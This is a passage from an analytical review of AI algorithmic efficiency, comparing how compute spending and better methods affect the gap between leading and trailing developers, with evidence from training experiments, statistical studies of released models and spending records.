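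They also describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic quality. In this case, better algorithms help developers that have more compute than their current algorithms can exploit, while those with too little compute gain nothing until they buy more. Efficiency would then advance the frontier without lowering costs for small developers.

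Fogelson and colleagues point out that a scale-dependent gain works like faster growth in the leader's investment, so it delays convergence on measures with a limit but does not prevent it. The bias towards scale in the experiments may reflect where research money went, and if so it could change. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they worked at companies whose compute was growing quickly. A lasting shortage of compute would give them reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as some academic groups already do.

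### When better models speed up their owner's research

A leader may also improve its methods faster than its followers because its best model helps with the research. Suppose a follower's efficiency still improves fourfold a year, but an in-house model speeds up the leader's research by 20% and none of the extra gain reaches the follower. The leader's efficiency then improves by 4 to the power 1.2, or 5.3-fold, a year. A follower that always spends a tenth as much as the leader falls a further 1.2 months behind each year, instead of trailing by a constant interval. If the model doubles the speed of research, the gap grows by 4.3 months a year. These inputs are again illustrative.

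Better algorithms produce a more capable model, which does more research and finds better algorithms, but each new improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without growth in compute or staff. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. One point on the index corresponds to roughly 17% more effective compute. If efficiency has historically grown about as fast as research effort, with both roughly tripling each year, progress would keep accelerating once an extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

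Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual return is 9%. They base this on reports from Anthropic's engineers that they worked about four times as fast with Claude, and on the 16 points the company's models had gained since early 2025, when AI coding agents were new. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true return below 9%, but they also think the return is rising.

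Much depends on the assumption that efficiency and research effort grew at the same rate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it. If software had improved about 1.8 times as fast as research effort grew, a return of 9% per point would already be enough. Outsiders cannot settle this because the companies do not publish how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models.

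The leader can pull away from its rivals without crossing that threshold, because any speed-up it keeps to itself widens the gap. Crossing the threshold would make the gap widen faster and faster. Money can reinforce the effect. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a loop in which higher output pays for more research. A single company has a similar loop when a better model brings in revenue that buys more chips.

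Other forces hold the leader back. METR set AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model, and they found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Even the richest company has to ration the compute it uses to test new ideas, though a shortage would hurt a poorer rival more. The model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a delay before a better system makes research more productive. It also makes improvements harder to find as capability advances, so a follower can find them more easily than the leader can.

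How quickly methods leak may matter more than any of this. If the follower learns each of the leader's methods d years late, the lag formula becomes

lag in years = (ln R + d × ln e) / ln(s × e)

With the earlier inputs, if the leader can keep its advances secret for six months, a follower spending a tenth as much trails by 14 months instead of 11. If AI-assisted research raised the yearly gain in efficiency from fourfold to a hundredfold, the lag would fall to just under 10 months, and it would approach six months as research sped up further. But the leader's advantage in effective compute would grow from 20-fold to 100-fold, so the follower would be much less able to compete despite the shorter lag.

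## Training experiments: whether gains depend on scale

The lag formula and the meek-models argument both assume that a better method helps small and large training runs equally. Suppose instead that a new method makes one developer's $10 million run twice as efficient and a richer developer's $1 billion run ten times as efficient. Measured in the compute the old method would have needed, the richer developer's advantage grows from 100-fold to 500-fold. The poorer developer could copy the method the day it appeared and still end up further behind in capability than before.

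To test whether gains depend on scale, researchers treat the compute multiplier as a function of scale. If an old method with compute C gives the same result as a new method with compute C / f(C), then f(C) is the new method's *compute-equivalent gain* at that scale. A constant f shifts the whole scaling curve sideways. If f grows with C, the gain is scale-dependent and the new curve is also steeper.

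### Many improvements, small gains

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson assumed equal gains in their meek-models paper and have since helped to test that assumption. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) began with ablation experiments, which change one component of a model at a time to measure its contribution. They used a very small model, with 3.6 million parameters, built on the Transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models. For each version, they measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

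A better way of rescaling the signals inside the network gave a 1.87x efficiency gain. Replacing an older optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters during training) with AdamW gave 1.67x. Rotary encoding, a newer way of representing word order, gave 1.44x, and a new activation function gave 1.17x. The choice of schedule for the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is, made less than 5% difference.

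Together with the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, these gains should have multiplied to 21.7x, but the measured total was 7.9x. Four of the changes made to Transformers since 2017 should have given 3.55x together but gave 1.33x. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T. Swapping a single part therefore exaggerates what that part contributed. For the same reason, a company cannot simply combine Amodei's gains of 1.2x and 2x by multiplying them if it measured each one separately.

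### Where the gap grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, and tuned the learning rate for each family. They subtracted 1.9 from every loss as the part no model can remove, and fitted a curve to what was left:

LSTM: avoidable loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: avoidable loss = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

Increasing compute tenfold removes 14% of the LSTM's avoidable loss and 19% of the Transformer's. By the two equations, the Transformer's compute advantage at equal loss grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gives a gap of about 77-fold.

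A Transformer with its post-2017 components removed had an exponent of −0.089. Gundlach and colleagues treat that as practically the same slope as the modern Transformer's, and conclude that those components help equally at every scale. But this small difference would roughly double the newer components' advantage if it were extrapolated as far as they extrapolate the LSTM's.

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most of any increase in compute (C) on size, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and text only as C^0.27. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally, an approach called Chinchilla scaling after the model that demonstrated it. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the older advice would waste if Hoffmann's scaling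 law is correct, but did not train models to test the switch. Their formula gives almost no waste at 10¹⁹ operations, a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. The old advice would have wasted very little of a university's compute on a small model, but most of a large company's. It is unclear whether the large companies followed it, since many never published their recipes.

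Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of about 3,360x at 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they take as typical of a notable model in 2023. They attribute 352x to the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers, 3.7x to Chinchilla scaling and 2.6x to everything else. Because these factors multiply, their shares are measured in logarithms, and the first two make up 88% of the total. Ho and colleagues' estimate from published models, 22,000x, is about 6.5 times as large.

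At 10¹⁶ operations, by contrast, the whole gain might be only about 20x, less than the 32x that a decade of Moore's law would bring through better chips. So the cost of trailing may also fall more slowly than the headline rates suggest, at least for modest targets. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 LessWrong post, discusses a real case that fits this pattern. Nanochat, a small open project, matched OpenAI's GPT-2 for $73 of computing, while the original cost about $43,000 in 2019. The cost therefore fell 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. These two prices are firmer than the post's breakdown of the fall, which is a rough guess. It attributes roughly 6x to cheaper hardware, which leaves about 1.9-fold a year for better data, algorithms and engineering, well below Amodei's guess of 4x.

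### What a steeper curve does to a follower

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has benefited developers with large budgets more than smaller ones. This is plausible as history, but it bears less directly on competition among today's developers, all of whom already use Transformers. The paper's own argument about baselines shows why. If ever-larger Transformers are built with the same methods, their efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but does not grow at all when measured against ordinary Transformers.

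A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute still needs ten times as much to catch up, but the leader's avoidable loss is now 19% below the follower's instead of 14%. The gap widened this way once, when the field changed architecture. For algorithms to widen it again, someone would have to find another method that makes loss fall faster as compute grows, or the leader would have to keep a new method to itself.

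### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so the 3,360x figure depends on extrapolating across five more orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this extrapolating "heroically". When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it in every case, so the claim about their share is more robust than the total.

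The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia chips of a model introduced in 2017. The LSTM was a plain single-layer design of a kind available in 2012, and few researchers have worked out how to scale such models well. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a modern descendant of the LSTM performs better than Transformers for the same compute. Some of the measured gap may therefore reflect the years of effort spent tuning Transformers and not LSTMs.

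Tuning matters so much because loss falls so slowly as compute increases. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2% error in the loss becomes a 40% error in the estimated compute.

### Sorting innovations into two kinds

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divide innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help large models but do little for small ones or even harm them. From published results, they estimate gains of 20–50x for the Transformer, 7–11x for mixture-of-experts models and 4.8–7x for sparse attention, in which each token is compared with only some of the earlier ones. They class all three as compute-dependent. They estimate gains of about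 1.7x each for rotary encoding and layer normalisation, which they class as compute-independent.

Some of these estimates are crude. The 11x comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, which also differed in many other ways. Sanderson and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment with small versions of GPT-2 in two sizes. They trained each version for 50,000 steps and compared how quickly it reached the unmodified model's final loss. A value below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

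| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Multi-query attention (a memory-saving variant) | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| FlashAttention (a faster way to run the same operations) | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| The last three together | 3.48x | 1.80x |

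The two compute-dependent methods improved with size, as the theory predicts, but only from harmful to roughly neutral. The reported figures are also puzzling, because in the larger model both methods finished with a lower loss than the unmodified version, which by the paper's definition should give a gain above 1. The supposedly compute-independent methods lost about half their combined benefit when the model roughly doubled in size. If that continued, they would help small developers more than large ones. Two sizes so close together cannot establish a trend in either direction.

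Josephson (2025), a member of the team, estimates in the summary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that perhaps 99% of all historical gains were compute-dependent. The estimate must come from the published results, because the team's own experiment found no clear gain from any compute-dependent method.

### Optimisers: gains that may shrink

Experiments on optimisers have used much larger models, and their results conflict. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned eleven optimisers with unusual care on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The best newer ones, such as Muon, were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest. Many earlier claims of a twofold speedup came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. In one popular recipe, adjusting only the learning rate made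 AdamW up to twice as fast.

Qiu and colleagues found a gain that stayed at about 1.4x from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when they adjusted the training settings correctly as the models grew. With the wrong adjustments, the gain vanished at larger sizes. So a gain can appear to depend on scale because of the experimenter's tuning rather than the method.

Work from 2026 has not settled whether gains from better optimizers shrink with scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports that a modified Muon was 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, and that it still beat AdamW at 8 billion. The advantage at 1.2 billion grew with longer training. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts that the benefit will fade as models grow, possibly to nothing. Either way, the disputed speedups are mostly below 1.5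 times, too small to determine who leads.

### Mixture of experts: gains that probably grow

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can have far more parameters than an ordinary "dense" model for the same computation. Gundlach and colleagues did not test this design and assumed it gives a 2x efficiency gain at every scale.

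Tian, Chen and colleagues (*Towards Greater Leverage*, 2025) trained more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters and found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones grows with compute. Their formula predicted that the advantage would exceed 7x at 10²² operations. To check this, they compared a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token with a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters, both trained on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model performed slightly better with about a seventh of the computation. This comparison confirms the size of the gain at one scale, but the evidence that the gain grows comes from the many smaller runs.

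Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites another study that estimates the gain at 20x for only 10²⁰ operations, so the direction is better established than the size. If 7x replaced 2x in Gundlach's total, the scale-dependent share would rise from 88% to about 97%.

This is the best recent evidence for scale dependence, but the gains don't go only to the leaders. Tian's team works at Ant Group, a Chinese company well behind the frontier, and published the formula. DeepSeek-V3 is also a mixture-of-experts model, and its final run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while the dense Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on better chips. A follower that can afford a run of 10²² operations or more gets much of the gain, while a university that can afford only 10¹⁹ gets less and also needs memory for all the parameters that the model leaves idle.

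### Data: gains that favour small models

None of these experiments varied the training text. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) combined published model designs with public text collections from 2019 to 2025 and tested the resulting models on fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data improved efficiency 12x and better designs 3.7x. As with Gundlach's components, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the two, which would be 44x. It was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15x over six years.

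These text collections are free to download, so anyone could have made most of the progress at this scale. Patel and Han suspect that better text matters less for large models, which have room to absorb mediocre text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) support this in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on samples of a web archive, with and without the filters that developers use to remove poor text. In their smallest sample, unfiltered text gave the worst results at low compute and the best at high compute. The gain from filtering thus shrinks with scale, though slowly in practice. For a full archive of 240 trillion tokens, they predict that unfiltered text could overtake text filtered with RefinedWeb, a well-known set of filters, at around 10³⁰ operations, far more than any training run has used so far.

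### Reinforcement learning, and who discovers what

No comparable curve exists for reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress since 2024. Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning probably depend on scale, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce the success, and because small models level off early, but it considers the evidence inconclusive. A clean test would be hard to design. Reinforcement learning comes after several other stages of training, and it matters most for tasks unlike those it trained on, where there is no agreed way to measure performance.

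Scale may also affect who finds new methods. If a method looks useless in a small model, a developer that can afford only small models will discard it. Josephson argues that this gives rich laboratories a lasting advantage, because their "small" experiments already use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips. Forethought points out, however, that a strongly scale-dependent method becomes harder to miss as everyone's compute grows. By now, even a clumsy Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM. A follower with a growing budget might therefore rediscover a leader's secret method a few years later without help, and could use a published one straight away. According to Wen and colleagues, the notable early adopter of a Muon-type optimiser for a large production model was the Chinese developer Moonshot, with Kimi K2.

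## Statistical studies of hundreds of released models

Training experiments isolate the effect of one change, but usually in models far smaller than those that companies sell. Other researchers use public data on the training compute, release dates and benchmark scores of released models. Their studies include frontier models, but the researchers have to infer what each developer did from only a few numbers.

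### The first estimates

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI published an influential early estimate in 2020. They looked for later programs that matched the image classifier AlexNet's 2012 accuracy with less training compute. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. This rate is the 1.68x a year that Amodei quotes as his team's figure.

Language models rarely land on exactly the same score, so *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fits a scaling law to models from 2012 to 2023:

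L = E + A / (N × q)^α + B / (D × r)^β

L is the loss, E the part of it that no model can remove, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The multipliers q and r represent better methods and grow at a constant yearly rate. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold a year, but growth in compute contributed more to performance than better methods did.

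The formula gives every developer the same efficiency in a given year. Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that some developers have better methods than others and decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. If a developer with excellent methods can lead with a modest dataset, while weaker rivals compensate with enormous ones, the models with the most data will look only slightly better than the rest. A statistician would then conclude that data matters little and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time.

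The 2024 estimate shows signs of such a bias. Its exponent for data is about 0.04, whereas experiments that hold methods fixed give about 0.37. In a rough first calculation, Whitfill finds that the estimated growth rate could be nine times too high, in which case the true rate would be about 1.13x a year rather than 3x. But the estimate could also be too low, if the developers with the best methods also have the most data. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year appears as 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

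### Separating compute from technique

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, deal with part of this problem by giving each major developer its own level of efficiency. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and fitted this equation:

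ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + b × log₁₀(C) + t + d + m

Here y is the model's score, adjusted so that random guessing earns zero, and C is its training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which can keep rising as the score approaches 100%. The term t depends on when the model was released and captures progress that all developers share. The term d depends on the developer, and m is the remainder specific to the individual model.

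The estimated value of b, the gain in log-odds from ten times the compute, is 0.79, enough to lift a score of 50% to 69%. Any other gain in log-odds is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10 to the power of that gain divided by b. Models from the last nine months of the data have log-odds 0.69 higher than equally large models from the first year, so shared progress had the same effect as 7.5 times the compute. Over the roughly 19 months between the midpoints of the two periods, that is about 3.5x a year, close to Amodei's guess of 4x.

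Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They get this range by dividing two models' scores among the parts of the equation. Compute accounts for 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in their last. By their figures, compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two, enough by itself to explain the whole rise in score from 30% to 85%.

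Better methods made a much larger difference below the frontier. The least training compute a major developer used to reach an adjusted score of 15% fell 50-fold, from about 1.3 × 10²³ operations for Google's Flan-UL2 to 2.5 × 10²¹ for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and the developer's own techniques contributed about equally to this reduction. If smaller developers are included, the reduction is close to 8,000-fold.

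This pattern fits Amodei's argument that bigger training runs advance the frontier while better methods make earlier capabilities cheap. However, the 50-fold figure relies on Minitron, which Nvidia made by trimming a larger model of its own and training what was left to imitate the original. The count of operations leaves out the larger model, so it understates the compute a developer starting from nothing would need. The 15% threshold is also low, given that the best model scores 85%.

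### How far the frontier result can be trusted

The 5,000-fold growth in compute is the study's least reliable number, and the 80–90% figure depends on it. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, within the first period, and was much stronger than Llama 2 70B, so the data for that period must omit it. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* puts Claude 3 Opus, which used similar training compute to GPT-4, at 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about 20 times as much as Llama 2. If the comparison starts from GPT-4 instead, compute grew about 250-fold.

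The end point is also doubtful. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's compute, and for closed models Mertens and colleagues rely on estimates from LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is 4 × 10²⁷ operations. If frontier compute grew fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's dashboard, it rose only about 22-fold in the 23 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 also looks strangely inefficient in the regression compared with OpenAI's other models, as it would if its compute were greatly overestimated.

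To check their result, they removed the models that depend on LifeArchitect.ai. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, to which they assign about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. That figure matches a calculation using all 671 billion of the model's parameters, but V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion for each token. Counting only those gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, just four times as many as Llama 2 70B. The published breakdown for this check is also inconsistent, because its parts add up to a gain of 1.2 in log-odds, while the two scores imply 1.8 and the stated total is 2.5.

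The table below shows how the result changes with these inputs. It compares the logarithm of the growth in compute with the logarithm of the 7.5-fold shared gain, and leaves out differences between individual developers and models. A full answer would require refitting the equation to corrected data.

| Comparison | Growth in compute | Compute's share of the combined gain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, as published | 5,000x | 81% |
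| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, with the published figure for GPT-4.5 | 250x | 73% |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, on a fivefold yearly trend | 22x | 61% |
| Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3, all parameters | 79x | 68% |
| Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3, active parameters | 4x | 41% |

The 7.5-fold figure is no more certain. When Mertens and colleagues fit the equation to the 61 largest models from major developers, ten times the compute raises the log-odds by only 0.47, while the effect of the later release period is slightly larger than before. Together these imply that shared progress among large models was worth about 51 times the compute, though the estimate is very rough with so few models. The same calculation for all 122 models from major developers gives 2.2 times, which is statistically indistinguishable from no progress. In the full sample, all the shared progress comes between the first and second periods, and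 none between the second and third. It seems unlikely that the field stopped improving in 2024, so the mix of models in each period may be influencing the result.

The 809 models are also not fully independent of one another. Most are fine-tuned versions, made by giving an existing model some further training, and 770 of those on the main leaderboard come from 211 base models. When a small developer fine-tunes someone else's model, the fine-tuned version is listed with the original's compute, so its apparent efficiency depends a good deal on the company that trained the base model.

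The choice of exam matters less. On a test of difficult mathematics, compute still accounts for about three quarters of performance at the frontier, and shared progress is worth 11x. But the study leaves out reasoning models, because the compute they use while answering is unknown. Adding ten of them reduced the estimated role of scale in frontier progress, though scale remained the largest factor. GPT-5, the next big release after the data end, also broke the pattern. OpenAI used a smaller model and focused on the later stages of training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but its total development probably used more, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

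Other estimates also give compute a smaller share of recent progress than 80–90%. Eli's *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* lists figures for software's share ranging from 35% to 55%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which shares its lead author with the 2024 estimate, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale and placed 179 models on it. The best models gained 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would have added about 0.3. The paper's estimate of the effect of compute implies that fivefold annual growth in compute adds another 0.27, which brings the sum close to the observed total.

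If about half of frontier progress comes from methods that everyone shares, a developer on a fixed budget advances at about 54% of the frontier's pace, almost exactly the figure from the lag formula. If compute accounts for 80–90% of progress, that developer advances at a fifth of the frontier's pace or less. The developer falls behind either way, but much faster in the second case. An even split may still understate how much money helps the leaders, because the experiments that produce better methods also need compute.

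### Techniques that belong to one developer

Mertens and colleagues use "secret sauce" to mean any consistent advantage a developer has over others with the same compute. It can come from private datasets, better engineering or a stronger model to learn from, as well as from secret algorithms. The most efficient developers needed up to 61 times less compute than the baseline group of small developers.

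Nvidia and Microsoft (about 60x each) and the Chinese start-up 01.AI (about 23x) had the largest estimated advantages, though none of them was a frontier leader. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic convert to roughly 10x and 9x, but the margins of error are too wide to clearly distinguish either company from the baseline. DeepSeek's estimate is only 2.3x, which is too low if the data count all the parameters of its mixture-of-experts models, as they seem to do for V3.

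A follower can therefore have proprietary techniques too, and they can make up for much of a shortfall in spending. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A private tenfold advantage in efficiency would roughly cancel that gap. But the study offers little evidence that such an advantage carries over to the frontier. Nvidia's and Microsoft's advantages came mostly from small models, and between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the developer's own techniques added only 0.3 to the log-odds, while compute added 2.9.

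For a newcomer that relies on published methods, trailing the frontier costs more than the headline figures indicate. Shared progress accounted for a factor of about 7.5 in the 50-fold reduction from Flan-UL2 to Minitron. Most of the rest came from Nvidia's advantage over Google, which the newcomer would have to reproduce, though it may not have to wait long to do so. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead with a new kind of training, and others then work out what it did and copy it. On that account, secrecy delays followers by the *d* in the lag formula.

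Efficiency also varies widely among models from the same developer. After adjusting for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile are 41 times as efficient at turning compute into test scores as those at the 10th. Some of this spread must come from errors in the compute estimates, and some comes from models that their developers tuned for particular tasks. But with a spread this wide, one unusually efficient model is poor evidence that its developer can produce another.

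### Matching an old score and advancing the frontier

Hernandez and Brown measured how little compute a later developer needed to match an old result. Amodei's argument also concerns how much better methods improve the results of a leading developer that keeps spending. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, calls the first quantity catch-up progress and distinguishes it from progress at the frontier. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because the models that match old results with less compute exist. Measuring progress at the frontier requires estimating how well a model trained with old methods and today's compute would have performed, since nobody trained one.

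A single invention can save different amounts of compute for a follower and a leader. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) compares how much less compute new methods need to match an old result with how much more old methods would need to match a new one. These factors differ if the gain depends on scale. By the equations that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, a follower using a Transformer could match an LSTM trained with 10¹⁷ operations for about a fourteenth of the compute. A leader that kept its budget and trained a Transformer with 10¹⁷ operations would get a result that an LSTM would need about 37 times as much compute to match.

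Other factors favor catching up over advancing the frontier, because only a follower can learn from the model it wants to match or know from the start that the result is possible.

To measure catch-up, Scher chose several score levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks and, for each level, drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, while a weighted average gave nearly 60-fold. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

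Seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which outperformed it with about an eleventh of the training compute. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, which makes it more expensive to use and offsets part of the saving in training. Scher estimates that it cost about $38 to run through the index, against $3.40 for the older model.

The method is also sensitive to models that reach a level first but use far more compute than necessary. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the levels, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute. Algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week, yet the trend line for that level shows the required compute falling 30,000-fold a year. When a critic raised this problem, Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which left the median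 at 16x and lowered the average to 44x. The same critic considered the method unreliable but still expected the compute needed to match a recent DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold over the following year.

Ho and colleagues used one set of scores to estimate efficiency gains both in reaching the frontier and in catching up to it. Efficiency improved about sixfold a year among models that set a new capability record, and ninefold among those that made the best use of their compute, whether or not they led. A search for models that reached fixed capability levels with less compute gave a median of tenfold a year. This ordering is consistent with catching up being easier than advancing, but the error margins overlap heavily. The sixfold figure also depends on how much extra compute raises capability, which they inferred from only twelve Llama models. It would be fourfold using the Llama 2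 family alone and twentyfold using Llama 3.1 alone.

### Why the estimates still disagree

In a February 2026 review, Epoch AI found that published estimates of yearly efficiency gains, including their error margins, range from about 1.1x to 300x. Its own best guess of tenfold a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released six years earlier, though their designs are not very different. Anson Ho, who wrote the review, thinks better training data explains much of the gap, along with a few methods whose benefits grow with scale. Every estimate also misses some of the progress in reinforcement learning and other late stages of training, because developers rarely publish how much compute those stages use.

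Efficiency is hard to estimate partly because researchers measure it as the improvement that compute does not explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth left over after counting labour and capital. Any error in the compute figures therefore carries over into the efficiency estimate. For closed models the figures can also be circular, since Epoch AI inferred the compute of some of them, including Claude 3 Opus, from their benchmark scores. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that where efficiency gains depend on scale, growth in compute can be mistaken for progress over time.

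Researchers also disagree about what to count. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* excludes data, distillation and chip-specific engineering. It attributes less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year, to core algorithms other than the Transformer and the correct balance of model size and text. It also warns of double counting. A company that buys more chips, finds that they sit idle more often and fixes the problem may record the fix as an efficiency gain, when it has only obtained the compute it paid for.

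Newer work has not narrowed the range much. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3x to 60x a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates, gives most weight to the cost of running models, and gets about 2.5x, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. The gap between 2.5x and Epoch AI's 10x makes a fairly small difference to followers. If the leader triples its spending every year, a follower that spends a tenth as much trails by about 14 months at 2.5x and 8 months at 10x.

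## Spending and price records: what was done with the savings

Amodei's argument depends on the claim that leading developers kept spending as their methods got better. This is easier to check than how fast methods improve, for which estimates differ enormously. Company accounts, stock-market filings and price lists now cover enough years to test the claim.

### The cost of a frontier training run

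Developers have spent more on training frontier models even as computation has become cheaper. Frontier training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. Measured in logarithms, bigger budgets account for about three quarters of the growth in training compute, and better chips for the rest.

Other records show slower growth. An earlier Epoch AI study estimated that final-run costs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 3.1. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive run to date, using data that extend to July 2026, and puts its cost at roughly ten times that of GPT-4's run after inflation. If GPT-4's run cost $40 million, the record is about $400 million, close to the $500 million in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A tenfold rise in forty months is about twofold a year, while growth of 3.5-fold a year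 would have brought the record to about $2.6 billion. Either growth has slowed, or the most expensive recent runs are missing because their developers disclose too little for anyone to estimate their cost.

Amodei was right that training runs would get more expensive, but his 2024 guess that one might cost more than $10 billion in 2026 looks too high. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Even if all of that went to research, and final runs took the same 9.6% share as in 2024, OpenAI's final runs would cost $4.8 billion in total.

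### Experiments, final runs and serving users

Final runs are a small part of what leaders spend on research. Denain and Wu note that chips sit idle more often during experiments, because of failed jobs and debugging, so final runs account for a larger share of the operations than of the money. They also note that MiniMax's share of 22.6% depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, the share is about 12%, close to OpenAI's. That is a lower bound, since the research spending still includes whatever MiniMax spent on developing those models. Even so, it leaves little evidence that followers divide their budgets differently from leaders, as they might if they could skip much of the exploring.

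Some of a company's compute spending goes to serving customers rather than to advancing the frontier. Epoch AI separates the two for MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their stock-market documents, and those for Anthropic come from press reports of its year-end projections.

| | Research compute | Compute for serving users | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4,100 million | $2,700 million | $4,500 million |
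| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | $53 million |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | $27 million |

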